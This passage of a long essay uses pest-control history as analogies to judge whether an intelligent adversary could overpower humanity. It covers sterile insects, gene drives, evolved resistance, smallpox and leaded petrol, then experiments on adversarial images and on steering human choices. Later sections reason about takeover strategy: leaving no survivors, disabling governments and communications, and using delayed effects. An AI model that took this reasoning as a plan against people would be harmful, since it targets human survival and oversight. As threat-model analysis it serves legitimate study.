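| 1 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 131,579 | 1.84 million | 250,000 |
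| 3 | 9,480 | 3.49 million | 125,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 9.39 million | 62,500 |
| 5 | 0 | 35.6 million | 31,250 |

With 9 million sterile males, one wild female in ten finds a fertile mate in the first generation, and the population halves. The insecticide also halves the population in the first generation, and continues to halve it in each one after that. But the sterile males become more effective as the wild ones become rarer. The factory releases another 9 million each generation, so the ratio of sterile to wild males rises from 9:1 to 18:1, then to 68:1 and about 950:1. With only 3 million, the wild population grows, slowly at first, and dilutes the sterile males until they make little difference.

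The dividing line follows from the equation. The population shrinks when N(t+1) is less than N(t), which means that rN/(N + S) must be less than 1. Rearranging gives

S > (r − 1)N

With r = 5 and 1 million wild males, the campaign needs more than 4 million effective sterile males. If it can supply only 3 million, it will succeed only if it starts with fewer than 750,000 wild males. A hard winter could therefore decide the outcome by killing a third of the wild insects before the releases begin. It could also do so by slowing their growth, since at r = 2.5 the campaign would need only a little over 1.5 million effective sterile males against the original 1 million wild ones.

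### Clearing the screwworm

In 1954 USDA tried the method on Curaçao, a Caribbean island, and eliminated the screwworm there within months. It began releasing flies in Florida in 1957 and in Texas in 1962. The campaign moved through Mexico during the 1980s and reached southern Panama in the late 1990s. By then, according to Gutierrez and colleagues, it had cost more than $750 million. Besides the flies, the money paid for quarantine areas to keep infested animals out and for chemicals that ranchers applied to wounds to kill the larvae.

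The programme then maintained a barrier of sterile flies at the Darien Gap, a stretch of rainforest between Panama and Colombia, because the fly still lived throughout South America. From 2000, releases there cost about $15 million a year. Flies sometimes got past. In 2016 they infested deer in the Florida Keys, a chain of small islands, and eradicating the flies there took 188 million sterile flies.

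Accounts differ on when the United States was free of the screwworm fly. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) gives 1966 as the year when people considered it eradicated, whereas Gutierrez and colleagues date the last locally acquired case to 1982. Between those dates, in 1972, the programme failed to prevent an outbreak of about 95,600 cases despite releasing roughly 1,900 sterile flies for every case. Judgements of the campaign could therefore reasonably have changed from triumph to failure between the late 1960s and 1972.

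### How much did the sterile flies do?

Gutierrez and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the sterile flies from that of the weather, using the cases reported each year in the south-western United States during the campaign, about 96 per cent of which came from Texas. A year tended to have more cases if the previous year had been mild at McAllen in southern Texas, which let more flies survive, or had brought heavy rain to north-western Mexico, a sign of monsoon winds that carry flies north. Together these two factors explained 63 per cent of the variation. The number of sterile flies released was not a significant predictor.

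This finding is weaker evidence against sterile flies than it sounds. The analysis had fewer than twenty yearly data points, which is few for detecting an effect. The programme also used reports of infested animals to decide where to send its flies. If managers released more flies in bad years, releases and cases would rise together even if the releases worked.

The same study estimates the average efficacy of the releases at about 1.7 per cent, a figure it describes as very rough. It used a model of the fly's life cycle to calculate how many perfectly competitive, perfectly placed sterile flies would wipe out the population in a given place. For Tuxtla-Gutiérrez, in tropical southern Mexico, the answer was 23 per square kilometre every two weeks. Real releases in Mexico ran at 386 per square kilometre every *week*, about 33 times as many, which implies an efficacy of 3 per cent. Adjusting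 for how many females had mated with sterile males in the field lowered the average to 1.7 per cent.

That adjustment is odd because it multiplies the 3 per cent by the share of females that had *not* mated with a sterile male, so a programme that reached more females would get a lower score. The 3 per cent is easier to defend, but it depends on how many wild flies the model starts with. At McAllen, two sterile flies per square kilometre every two weeks were enough in a simulation that began with very few wild flies, and 15 were enough in one that began with more. At either 3 or 1.7 per cent, most of the flies were wasted. If 1.7 per cent are effective, the factory would have to produce about 235 million flies to supply the 4 million effective males in the example above.

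In 1986 the ecologist J. L. Readshaw argued that cold weather had suppressed the fly, that its eradication was a "grand delusion", and that outbreaks would return with the warmth. This was a reasonable prediction. The weather in 1981 favoured the fly, and the regression predicted an outbreak for 1982 and large ones for 1991, 2007, 2009 and 2010, but none of them came. Although cold weather can shrink a population, it can't explain why the fly stayed away through decades of suitable years. I think this is much better evidence for the campaign than the regression is against it.

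Knipling's threshold suggests how both the cold and the releases could have been necessary. The cold winters from 1976 to 1980 cut the wild population while the factories kept working. Sterile flies released per case rose from about 1,900 in 1972 to between 100,000 and a million a year. Without the cold, the releases would probably have stayed below the threshold in Texas, as they had in 1972. But the wild flies that survived the cold would have bred again in the first mild year if there had been no releases.

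In tropical Mexico and Central America the cold helped little, and Gutierrez and colleagues credit the sterile flies instead. The flies could succeed because screwworms multiplied slowly there. Screwworms can double their numbers in 14 days under good conditions, but field populations in the tropics, where wounds to lay eggs in are scarce, took 54 to 139 days. If a generation lasts three weeks, those rates give r = 2.8 in good conditions and r = 1.1 to 1.3 in the tropics. The threshold then falls from 1.8 effective sterile males per wild male to between 0.1 and 0.3, which is low enough for even a wasteful campaign to succeed.

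### The fly's return

In 2023 the screwworm got past the Darien Gap and spread north. FOX 29's *New World screwworm in Texas* (2026) dates the first case in the United States to 3 June 2026, in Zavala County, Texas. For a while the outbreak seemed to be fading. KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* reports that USDA counted 30 cases in June, 14 in July and 4 in August. It also quotes Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins contrasting those numbers with the disaster people had forecast.

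Gibbs then reported 116 confirmed cases on 6 November, up nearly 55 per cent in about a week. Kite (2026), in *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*, reported 128 on 12 November across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Charles (2026), in *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*, put the November total at more than 100, over half of all cases since June, and attributed the surge to favourable temperatures and humidity. These numbers are still far below those of 1972, but the 1972 outbreak followed a year with only 473 cases.

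The United States is short of sterile flies. Rollins said in June that beating the screwworm back would take 400 to 500 million a week, and that the only plant in the hemisphere was making 100 million. *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas* (Birenbaum, 2026) reported that members of both parties agreed in June that production was far too low. A second plant opened that month in Chiapas, in southern Mexico, and by early September the government had released its billionth fly over Texas. But *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reported at the end of November that the shortage was still hampering the response. A larger plant in Texas, due to open in April 2027, should be able to supply 300 million a week. USDA has also bred a male-only strain, which it expects to double the useful supply because the females in an ordinary batch contribute little.

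A shortage of sterile flies does more harm than a shortage would with most other methods of pest control. Half the insecticide can still kill about half as many insects, but half the sterile flies a campaign needs may be too few to stop the wild population from growing. The next attempt then needs even more flies. Managers can avoid this by concentrating their flies on a few infested places, which is feasible while there are few such places.

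The country once had the capacity, releasing 500 million flies a week in the 1960s and 1970s, according to KSL. That was probably the peak, because Gutierrez and colleagues quote a figure that averages 135 million a week for the months before the 1972 outbreak. The plants closed after the threat had passed. Dave Taylor, an entomologist who had worked on the programme, attributed the closures to "somewhat overconfidence with the success of the program".

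The screwworm did not have to outwit anyone to come back, because people had removed it from only half of its range, and the success lasted only as long as somebody guarded the border with the other half.

### Gene drives

Sterile males leave no descendants, so a factory has to produce more of them for every generation. A gene drive instead spreads through the insects' own reproduction. Normally a parent with one copy of a gene passes it to half its offspring. A typical modern drive carries instructions for Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA at a chosen site. In the cells that make eggs and sperm, Cas9 cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. Those cells then have two copies, so the parent passes the drive to nearly all its offspring.

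If the copying always works and the drive does not harm its carriers, the share of chromosomes without the drive is squared each generation. If the drive starts on 12.5 per cent of chromosomes, that share falls from 0.875 to 0.766, 0.586, 0.344, 0.118 and 0.014. With no further releases, the drive is on 98.6 per cent of chromosomes after five generations.

In 2018 Kyrou, Crisanti and colleagues at Imperial College London tested a drive of this kind in *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria. The drive disrupts a gene called *doublesex*. Females with two disrupted copies are sterile and cannot bite, while males and most females with one copy can still breed and pass the drive on. The researchers set up two cages of 600 mosquitoes. In each cage, 150 males carried one copy of the drive, so it made up 12.5 per cent of the copies of the gene, as in the example above. Every mosquito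 had the drive after 7 generations in one cage and 11 in the other, and both populations then died out. The drive spread more slowly than in the ideal calculation, partly because its carriers leave fewer offspring on average. In later tests, populations in much larger indoor cages also collapsed, within about a year.

Cages are an easier test than the wild because they have no immigrant mosquitoes, dry season or distant villages. Nobody had released a gene drive into a wild population by the end of 2025. Target Malaria, a research project that hopes to use one in Africa, had released modified mosquitoes *without* a drive in Burkina Faso, but the country's government ordered it to stop in August 2025. The obstacle in that case was permission, which skill at designing mosquitoes does not provide.

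### What the successful campaigns had in common

The screwworm's defeat relied on several favourable circumstances that don't often occur together. The female mates once, and the population grows slowly in the tropics. The olive fly breeds fast and has plenty of fruit to lay its eggs in, and it has proved hard to eradicate with sterile releases. Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that wild and factory-bred olive flies may mate at different times, or that the factory-bred ones may compete badly. Sterile releases did help to clear the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, from the south-western United States, but farmers there were also growing cotton engineered to kill its caterpillars, which had already made the moth scarce.

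Nearly every success involved isolation, from Curaçao and the Florida Keys to the strip of pines on the Adriatic. The orchard programmes created it by covering so much land that few mated females could fly to the middle. On the mainland, the campaign had to push the fly back to the narrowest stretch of land available and then pay to keep it there.

The other requirement was mass-producing flies for decades. Knipling's idea can be stated in one line, but using it took more than forty years, several countries and hundreds of millions of flies a week. An agent with the same idea but no factory would have achieved nothing. In terms of the five conditions, the opening existed, people discovered it, and the flies never understood it. Nearly all the cost was in execution, and the success was reversed because people stopped paying to keep the flies from recovering.

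The sterile insect technique is therefore narrow but not small. It harms one species and spares the cattle, and it is good value, since the current outbreak could cost the south-western states $2.5 billion. But under the threshold S = (r − 1)N, a campaign against ten times as many flies needs ten times as many sterile males, even if the wild flies cannot tell them from fertile ones.

A gene drive avoids this constraint because the release can be small however large the population is, as long as the insects keep mating with one another. A small intervention against a large, scattered target probably has to be spread mostly by the target itself. Gene drives have so far been shown to spread this way only in cages.

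## How do pests recover from attacks they do not understand?

The screwworm returned to Texas without having changed. Other pests, including insects, rats and rabbits, have recovered from attacks that continued at full strength. They did not need to understand the attacks, because their populations changed until the attacks stopped working.

Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a population heading for extinction survives because some members have a protective trait that their offspring inherit. Neil's few moths that ignore the scent and father the next generation are a simple example.

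### The chance that one of them is already resistant

Suppose that, before the attack, each individual has a probability p of being resistant, independently of the others. The chance that a given individual is not resistant is 1 − p. The chance that none of N individuals is resistant is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one is resistant is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p, the chance that an individual is resistant, is one in a million, a population of 10 million has ten resistant members on average and a 99.995 per cent chance of having at least one. For a population of 10,000, that chance is about 1 per cent. The larger population is safer only because it has more members, who understand the attack no better than those in the smaller one.

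An attacker can also make p smaller. If survival takes two independent changes, each found in one in a million individuals, p falls to one in a trillion, and the population of 10 million has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a survivor. This is why doctors treat tuberculosis and HIV with several drugs at once.

One resistant animal does not guarantee a rescue, since it may die in an accident before it breeds. Suppose resistant animals leave 1.1 surviving offspring each on average, with the usual random variation. Each has about an 18 per cent chance of founding a lasting line, and the large population's chance of rescue falls from 99.995 per cent to about 83 per cent. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) calculates the total chance of rescue from either variants present at the start or new mutations. New mutations can appear for as long as the shrinking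 population keeps breeding, so a slow attack gives the population more chances to develop resistance than a fast one.

*Surviving environmental change*, which builds on the same model, finds that a larger population can sometimes have a higher risk of extinction if the protective variant was a handicap before the attack. Selection removes such a variant efficiently from a large population, but the variant may become common by luck in a small one.

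### Cockroaches and sweet bait

Since the mid-1980s, people have fought the German cockroach largely with baits that mix an insecticide with sugar. The baits worked very well, but within a few years pest controllers noticed cockroaches refusing to eat them. A population researchers collected in Florida in 1989 was avoiding the glucose in the bait.

The comment under Neil's essay that cockroaches now taste sugar as bitter is close to literally true. In *Changes in Taste Neurons Support the Emergence of an Adaptive Behavior*, Wada-Katsumata, Silverman and Schal (2013) recorded electrical signals from taste hairs on the mouthparts of ordinary and glucose-averse cockroaches. In ordinary cockroaches, sugars set off one kind of taste cell and caffeine, which is bitter, set off another. In glucose-averse cockroaches, glucose set off both kinds and weakened the signal from the sugar cell. Both strains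 responded similarly to fructose and caffeine, so the change was specific to glucose and a few related compounds.

The team also tested 19 populations from Puerto Rico, Russia, North Carolina and elsewhere, and found some averse cockroaches in seven. *Glucose aversion* (Wada-Katsumata and Schal, 2024) reports that the averse share ranged from 0.5 per cent in a population from Moscow to 30 per cent in one from Puerto Rico. A single major gene appears to control the trait. Nobody knows its origin, but it may have existed long before the bait, protecting the cockroach's ancestors from plant toxins that contain glucose.

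The glucose-averse cockroaches still cannot taste the insecticide. They reject the glucose that people added to make the bait attractive, which protects them from any poison mixed with it. Manufacturers had to change their recipes, at considerable cost, and switching to more complex sugars did not fully solve the problem. *Salivary Digestion Extends the Range of Sugar-Aversions in the German Cockroach* (Wada-Katsumata and Schal, 2021) reports that averse females began to drink four such sugars but stopped within seconds, because their saliva was breaking the sugars down into glucose. When the researchers mixed the saliva with a drug that blocks one of the enzymes responsible, the females accepted three of the four sugars again. A cockroach that takes only a sip of bait may also get a dose too small to kill it, which favours resistance to the insecticide itself.

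Learning can further protect cockroaches that are averse to glucose. After researchers paired glucose with a smell that cockroaches like, these cockroaches avoided the smell for at least three days. They may therefore also avoid a bait that has the same smell but contains no glucose.

The aversion to glucose is a disadvantage when there is no poison. *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes* (Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues, 2017) describes 48 caged populations that each started with ten ordinary and ten averse cockroaches and were given no poison. One copy of the gene is enough to make a cockroach averse, so if both types did equally well, a quarter of the descendants should have accepted glucose. After a year, more than a quarter accepted it on every diet, including those with hardly any glucose. A pest controller who stops using glucose for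 long enough could therefore expect it to work again, at least until the remaining averse cockroaches multiplied.

The aversion also interferes with mating. A courting male feeds the female a secretion containing maltose, which turns to glucose in her mouth, and averse females often climb off before mating. *Gustatory polymorphism mediates a new adaptive courtship strategy* (Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and Schal, 2023) reports that averse males produce more of a sugar that saliva breaks down slowly and start copulating sooner, before the female loses interest.

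### Melon flies that rejected sterile males

Sterile males work by deceiving females, and the melon fly evolved a partial defence against that too. The fly attacks melons, cucumbers, tomatoes and mangoes, and Japan would not let growers ship such crops from its south-western islands while the fly lived there. *Eradication of the Melon Fly, Bactrocera cucurbitae Coquillett, by Mass Release* (Kakinohana, Kuba and colleagues, 1997) describes the campaign to remove it. On the Okinawa islands, the wild population reached about 110 million flies in the peak season. In the south, where flies were densest, workers first distributed cotton strings soaked in insecticide and a scent that attracts males, which cut the number of wild males by about 95%. In November 1986, they began releasing 87 million sterile flies a week there.

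A female that preferred wild males now had a great advantage, because her eggs would hatch. The biologists Hibino and Iwahashi reported in 1991 that wild females on Okinawa had become unreceptive to sterile males. They compared them with females from Ishigaki, an island where no sterile males had yet been released. Factory-bred flies live and behave quite differently from wild ones, so a preference for normal courtship would have been enough, without any ability to detect sterility.

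*Incipient Post-Copulatory Isolation and Morphological Divergence in the Melon Fly, Bactrocera cucurbitae* (Kasuya, 1995) reports other differences between the two islands' flies, which had shared ancestors at most 420 generations earlier. In 1989 the Okinawan flies were larger on most measurements, and their females differed more from their males. Eggs from crosses between the islands hatched about 10 per cent less often than eggs from crosses within an island. This fits the idea that the releases had changed which flies could breed, but Kasuya does not rule out chance. The flies had probably reached Okinawa through a small founding group on another island, and small groups can drift apart without selection.

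The campaign succeeded anyway. According to *Release of genetically engineered insects*, its managers changed the release numbers to overcome the females' resistance and sent extra flies where traps were still catching wild ones. The authorities announced eradication on the Okinawa islands in November 1990, after releasing about 31 billion sterile flies.

Releasing more sterile males can overcome females' preference for wild males only if that preference is partial. If females become five times as likely to accept a wild male as a sterile one, five times as many sterile males restore the old odds. But if some females never accept a sterile male, they will multiply as if there were no campaign, however many sterile males are released. The outcome depends on whether the population collapses before such females become common. *The sterile insect technique is protected from evolution of mate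 discrimination* takes the optimistic view. Iwahashi, who worked on the Japanese programme, expected continuous releases to select for females that discriminate strongly against sterile males. Both can be right, since a campaign that collapses the population quickly leaves little time for selection.

### Rats and delayed poison

Rats are harder to deceive than flies. They are wary of anything new, and a rat that falls ill soon after trying a food will avoid it afterwards. Warfarin and similar poisons, which came into use around 1950, get round this caution by acting slowly. They block an enzyme that recycles vitamin K, which the body needs for blood to clot, and the rat bleeds to death days or weeks after it starts eating the bait. *New polymorphisms of Vkork1 gene related to anticoagulant resistance* lists this delay among the reasons for the poisons' popularity, because it prevents rats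 from learning to avoid them.

The delay kept rodents from learning to avoid the poison, but it did not stop them from inheriting resistance. *Adaptative evolution of the Vkorc1 gene in Mus musculus domesticus* reports that resistant brown rats were first detected in Britain in 1958, and resistant house mice in the early 1960s. Mutations in the gene for the enzyme seem to be the main cause. *Novel mutations in the VKORC1 gene of wild rats and mice* covers more than 250 animals from four continents, all trapped where people had used these poisons. The animals carried 23 mutations that alter the enzyme, 18 of them previously unknown, although the laboratory test could not confirm that every one causes resistance. So there may be many ways to survive the same poison, and p in the rescue formula is the chance of having any of them.

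Some populations lacked resistance mutations, either because none had arisen by chance or because the pests had not yet needed them. *VKORC1 sequence variants associated with resistance to anticoagulant rodenticides in Irish populations* found no genetic sign of resistance in 65 Irish rats, though it did find two of the most common resistance mutations in Irish mice.

Chemists responded in the 1970s and 1980s with stronger poisons of the same family. *Anticoagulant Rodenticides, Islands, and Animal Welfare Accountancy* notes that the most potent of these, especially brodifacoum, still kill rodents that resist the others. These poisons restored people's advantage over the rodents but are less selective. They stay in the body for a long time, so they can also kill the owls and foxes that eat poisoned rats.

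### Rabbits and a virus that changed

A virus, like a gene drive, appeals to an attacker because the target spreads it. European rabbits, which settlers brought to Australia in the mid-1800s, ruined crops and stripped the land. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus, which causes a mostly harmless skin growth in its South American host but a deadly disease, myxomatosis, in European rabbits. Mosquitoes carried it across the rabbits' whole Australian range within five years, and it cut the rabbit population by over 90 per cent.

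To track changes in the virus, the virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues infected laboratory rabbits, which had never been exposed to the disease, with virus from the field. Because these rabbits stayed the same, any change in the death rate had to come from the virus. The original strain killed 99.8 per cent. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that within two years slightly weaker strains, which killed 90 to 99 per cent, had become dominant even though people kept releasing the original. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* gives a range of 60 to 95 per cent for the weakened strains that came to dominate. Of 1,000 infected rabbits, two would survive the original strain and 100 would survive a strain that kills 90 per cent.

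People released myxoma virus to kill rabbits, but selection favoured the strains that infected the most new rabbits. Weaker strains spread better because mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on living rabbits, and a rabbit that takes longer to die gets more bites. Very weak strains spread less well because the rabbit's immune system could control them. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that this left moderately weakened strains with the advantage.

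The rabbits were also becoming resistant. Researchers measured this by giving wild rabbits a fixed, weakened strain of the virus. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that the share that died fell with each yearly outbreak. The virus had at first become milder, but by the 1990s some strains caused the immune system to collapse and killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original strain had. This was probably an adaptation to rabbits that had become harder to kill.

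A separate release in France spread the virus across Europe, where it also weakened at first and the rabbits became resistant. Since the same thing happened twice, Australia's result is unlikely to have been an accident. Anyone who attacks with something that copies itself has to expect the copies to change. A gene drive has a similar weakness, because a mutation at the site it cuts can block it.

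### Smallpox and rinderpest

People have deliberately eradicated two infectious diseases, smallpox in humans and rinderpest in cattle. Both viruses had enormous populations and mutated like any others, so the rescue formula might suggest they should have escaped.

Variation did little to help smallpox survive vaccination. A virus can reproduce only inside a host, and smallpox usually couldn't reproduce in a vaccinated person. If each case would infect five people in a population with no immunity, then making more than four-fifths of people immune brings the average number infected by each case below one, and the outbreak dies out. A vaccinated person's immune system also recognises many parts of the smallpox virus. The virus would have needed many changes at once to escape, so p was tiny.

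Smallpox infected only people, and those who recovered stopped carrying it, so the virus had no other host in which to survive. Its rash made cases easy to recognise, so health workers could find the last ones and vaccinate everybody around them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

Rinderpest was similar in the relevant ways. One vaccine gave cattle long-lasting protection against every strain, and although buffalo and antelope could catch the virus, they could not sustain it for long without cattle. A campaign across Africa between 1962 and 1976 almost eradicated the virus. Governments then relaxed their efforts, the virus survived in a few pockets, and in the early 1980s it spread through much of the continent again. A later campaign used a heat-tolerant vaccine and searched for the remaining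 pockets. The last known outbreak was in 2001, and rinderpest was officially declared eradicated in 2011.

Neil cites mass vaccination against smallpox as an example of "one fell swoop", but the last natural case came 181 years after Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796. Eradication could take that long because the virus never evolved resistance to the vaccine. Laboratories still hold both viruses, so the eradication depends on people continuing to guard them.

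### What people have instead of fast generations

Evolution would be far too slow to help people. Suppose one individual in a million is resistant to an attack and the resistant share doubles every generation. Nearly the whole population would be resistant after 20 generations. Melon flies on these islands have seven generations a year, so they would reach that point in under three years, while people would need about 500 years. With 8.3 billion people alive, one in a million is 8,300 people scattered around the world. They might be enough to save the species, but they would be a weak opponent.

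People can spread a defense much faster than cockroaches can. A resistant cockroach passes its protection only to its descendants, whereas a laboratory that identifies a poison can tell everyone. Institutions also protect people who don't know about the danger, as when a food regulator recalls a contaminated product before most customers have heard of the contaminant.

Varied habits may help even before anyone discovers the problem. Some people live far from cities, refuse new medicines or keep cash at home, and any of these habits could protect them from an attack. If one person in 10,000 lived in a way that kept them out of reach, 830,000 people would escape. But the formula assumes that each person's chance is independent. Billions of people rely on the same few phone operating systems and on shared supplies of power and food, so an attack through one of those could reach most of them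 at once.

Leaded petrol shows how slowly humans can respond. Oil companies began selling petrol with a lead additive in 1923 because it made engines run more smoothly. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year, and some health experts warned against spreading lead through the streets. An American government committee nevertheless found no good reason to ban it. For decades most people breathed the exhaust without knowing it was harming them.

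The harm from lead was hard to detect partly because almost everybody had been breathing it, so there was nobody to compare them with. The geochemist Clair Patterson came across the problem while measuring tiny amounts of lead in rocks, because lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount, and he later traced the rise through layers of old snow in Greenland. Studies of children then linked lead to lower intelligence.

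Regulators also had reason to act because lead ruins catalytic converters, which most new American cars had from 1975 to reduce smog. Drivers who switched to unleaded petrol to protect their cars also countered a poison that many of them had never thought about. Average blood lead in the United States fell from about 13 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to about 3 around 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after the first sale.

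This suggests that people can eventually find a hidden harm, but leaded petrol was in some ways an easy case. Nobody designed it to hurt people, although the companies that sold it defended it for decades. It also did limited damage to each person, so plenty of scientists stayed healthy enough to discover the cause. Even so, the recovery was incomplete, because cleaner air did not restore the intelligence that exposed children had already lost.

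### One decisive blow

Recovery in all these cases requires survivors. Resistant cockroaches have to breed, and a scientist who might identify the attack has to be alive and able to tell somebody. Neil's proposal to leave no survivors would therefore prevent both evolved resistance and a scientific response, but the attack would have to reach every refuge and finish before the target adapts.

It is very hard to kill every member of a large population. An attack that killed 99.8 per cent of people, as the original myxoma strain killed rabbits, would leave more than 16 million alive. Killing 90 per cent, roughly Nielsen's threshold for a "recipe for ruin", would leave 830 million, about the world's population in the late eighteenth century. To leave fewer than one survivor on average, an attack would have to fail less than once in 8.3 billion times.

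An attacker that wants control rather than extinction would only need to disable the governments, laboratories and communications through which people organise a response, and could deal with the survivors later. This version of the reply is stronger, because 16 million frightened people with no electricity might not recover in time to resist. An intelligent attacker could also adjust to whatever the survivors did, as people did when they developed stronger rat poisons, though each further round would add to the effort the attack needed.

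The speed an attack needs depends on how quickly its target can respond. People took two centuries to eradicate smallpox, and that was fast enough. When people are the target, their response time varies. They took decades to deal with leaded petrol, but they responded to the new coronavirus much faster. Quarantines began within weeks, scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators had authorised vaccines by December. A delayed effect, like that of the rat poisons, would help the attacker because people would start responding only once they noticed something wrong.

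An attacker must choose between killing as many pests as possible now and leaving a refuge where some survive, which slows the spread of resistance. Farmers already face this choice. The diamondback moth, a pest of cabbages, has evolved resistance to every class of synthetic insecticide, and some crops now make their own insecticide, a bacterial toxin called Bt. *Genetics-based methods for agricultural insect pest management* (Alphey and Bonsall, 2017) explains why farmers who grow such crops leave some land without the toxin. The crop makes enough of it to kill any insect with fewer than two copies of a resistance gene. Suppose 10 million insects feed on the crop and one in a million has two copies, so ten survive. If they can mate only with one another, all their offspring are resistant. If a nearby refuge supplies 500,000 ordinary insects, nearly all the survivors mate with those instead,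 and their offspring inherit one copy and die on the crop.

Because farmers do not expect to kill all the pests, they do better by deliberately sparing some. But an attacker that tries to kill everyone and narrowly fails leaves only the individuals its method cannot reach. If the survivors are people, they may also know what the method was.

Conservationists have killed every rat on some islands, using the same family of poisons that mainland rats evolved to resist. On South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, glaciers divided the rats into isolated groups, so a team could clear the island one section at a time. The team still had to put bait within reach of every rat, which took helicopters, three seasons between 2011 and 2015, and about 300 tonnes of bait.

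## Do people have weak points that a small push could exploit?

Attacks on pests exploit behavior the pests cannot help. Male moths fly to a scent, female screwworms mate only once, and rats keep eating food that has not yet made them ill. The existence condition holds against people only if they have a comparable weakness in their senses, choices or beliefs, or in the societies that keep them alive.

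People have at least one weakness much like the moth's. In December 1997 a Japanese television network broadcast an episode of *Pokémon* in which red and blue light flashed about twelve times a second for a few seconds. Ambulances took 685 viewers to hospital, some of them with seizures. The flashes took almost no effort to produce, and understanding them would not have protected a child who was already looking at the screen. But fewer than one in a thousand of the millions of viewers went to hospital, and broadcasters soon adopted limits on flashing images. An opponent of humanity would need something that works on far more people.

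### Altered pictures

Neural networks that recognise images have a well-known weakness of this kind. Researchers who know how each pixel affects a network's answer can change every pixel slightly to favour a wrong answer, and the network may then confidently label an elephant a clock. A person shown the same picture usually sees an elephant with some faint noise on it.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the noise also influences people. In one experiment, participants saw two altered copies of a photograph, one that networks scored as more like a cat and one that networks scored as more like a truck, and were asked which was more cat-like. The photograph could show something unrelated, such as an omelette, so the question had no sensible answer. Participants could look for as long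 as they liked.

In three such experiments, with a total of 1,174 participants, people chose the same copy as the networks about 54 to 56 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. With the smallest change, 2 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness, people in the cat-and-truck type of experiment did so 52 per cent of the time. A neural network that had played no part in designing the changes made the matching choice 85.3 per cent of the time. People asked only to name what an altered picture showed made few mistakes. The noise therefore affects people's choices only when they have almost nothing else to base them on. A two-point bias would change 20,000 answers in a million, which might be useful to an advertiser but would not disable anyone.

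An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks dropped to near chance once the experimenters controlled for details such as the choice of images and answer options. Veerabadran and colleagues used subtler images and added controls, such as a mirror image of the same noise, so the small effect they found is probably real.

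Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got much larger effects by designing the changes with networks trained to withstand small alterations. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. When the changes were designed only to hide the original animal, about 90 per cent of answers no longer named it. When they were designed to make people see a particular animal, people chose that animal 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. Changes of the same overall size designed with an ordinary network had little effect.

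These changes were small compared with the difference between two unrelated photographs, but larger than those in Veerabadran and colleagues' paired pictures. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for such networks, the limit allows a typical change of about 20 steps out of 255, whereas the maximum in Veerabadran and colleagues' pictures was 16. Faint noise does not fool the tougher networks, so the changes probably have to add something that resembles the new animal, and people recognise it too.

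A moth also responds to a good imitation, but the copied scent makes it fly into a glue trap, whereas a person who mistakes a dog for a bird in a picture only gives a wrong answer. To cause harm, such a picture would have to reach someone who acts on it without a second look, such as a driver glancing at a road sign. The effect held for viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds, and it is unclear how well it would hold for longer ones.

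### Steered choices

An adversary that interacts with the same person many times can learn from what they do. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such an adversary. They first trained a neural network to imitate people, using records of 484 volunteers playing a simple game. They then had the adversary practise against this network until it learned to steer the network's choices. Finally, they tested the adversary against 157 real people.

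On each turn of the game, the player picks the left or the right square and sees a happy or a sad face. The adversary decides beforehand which squares will give a reward on that turn. Its goal is to make the player choose one side, say the left, more often, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the whole game. People chose the adversary's target side 70 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent one might expect from equal rewards.

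The adversary did this by assigning the right side's rewards to turns when the player was likely to choose left and miss them. On the left, it gave rewards often at first and then only occasionally, which was enough to keep the player coming back. Some players tended to try the right once and return to the left if they got nothing. For these players, the adversary withheld the reward when they tried the right and placed one there on the next turn, after they had gone back to the left.

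The researchers tried the method on two more tasks. In one, 139 people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary raised the average number of mistakes in 350 turns from 9.5 to 11.7 by choosing when the rare shapes appeared. In the other, people invested money with a partner that decided how much to return. An adversary seeking the most profit learned, without being told the tactic, to repay well in the early rounds, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and return nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random.

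This is better evidence for the existence condition than the altered pictures are, because the adversary changed what people did. It also suggests that knowing the target matters. The adversary that had practised on the imitation of people steered it to the chosen side 76 per cent of the time, but one that had practised on a standard learning algorithm did so only 58 per cent of the time. A stronger agent with a more accurate model of people could presumably steer them further.

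But the adversary also controlled every reward the players received, and the players had little at stake and could not discuss the game with anyone. Few agents have that much control over anyone's life, although an app that decides what its users see has some. *Attractor Inversion*, a study from 2026, models the players with a network of only four units and finds that the adversary shifts their underlying preference instead of tricking them turn by turn. It offers a way to audit reward schedules for this effect, so an inspector may be able to detect and counter the steering even when users don't notice it.

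### Persuasion by chatbots

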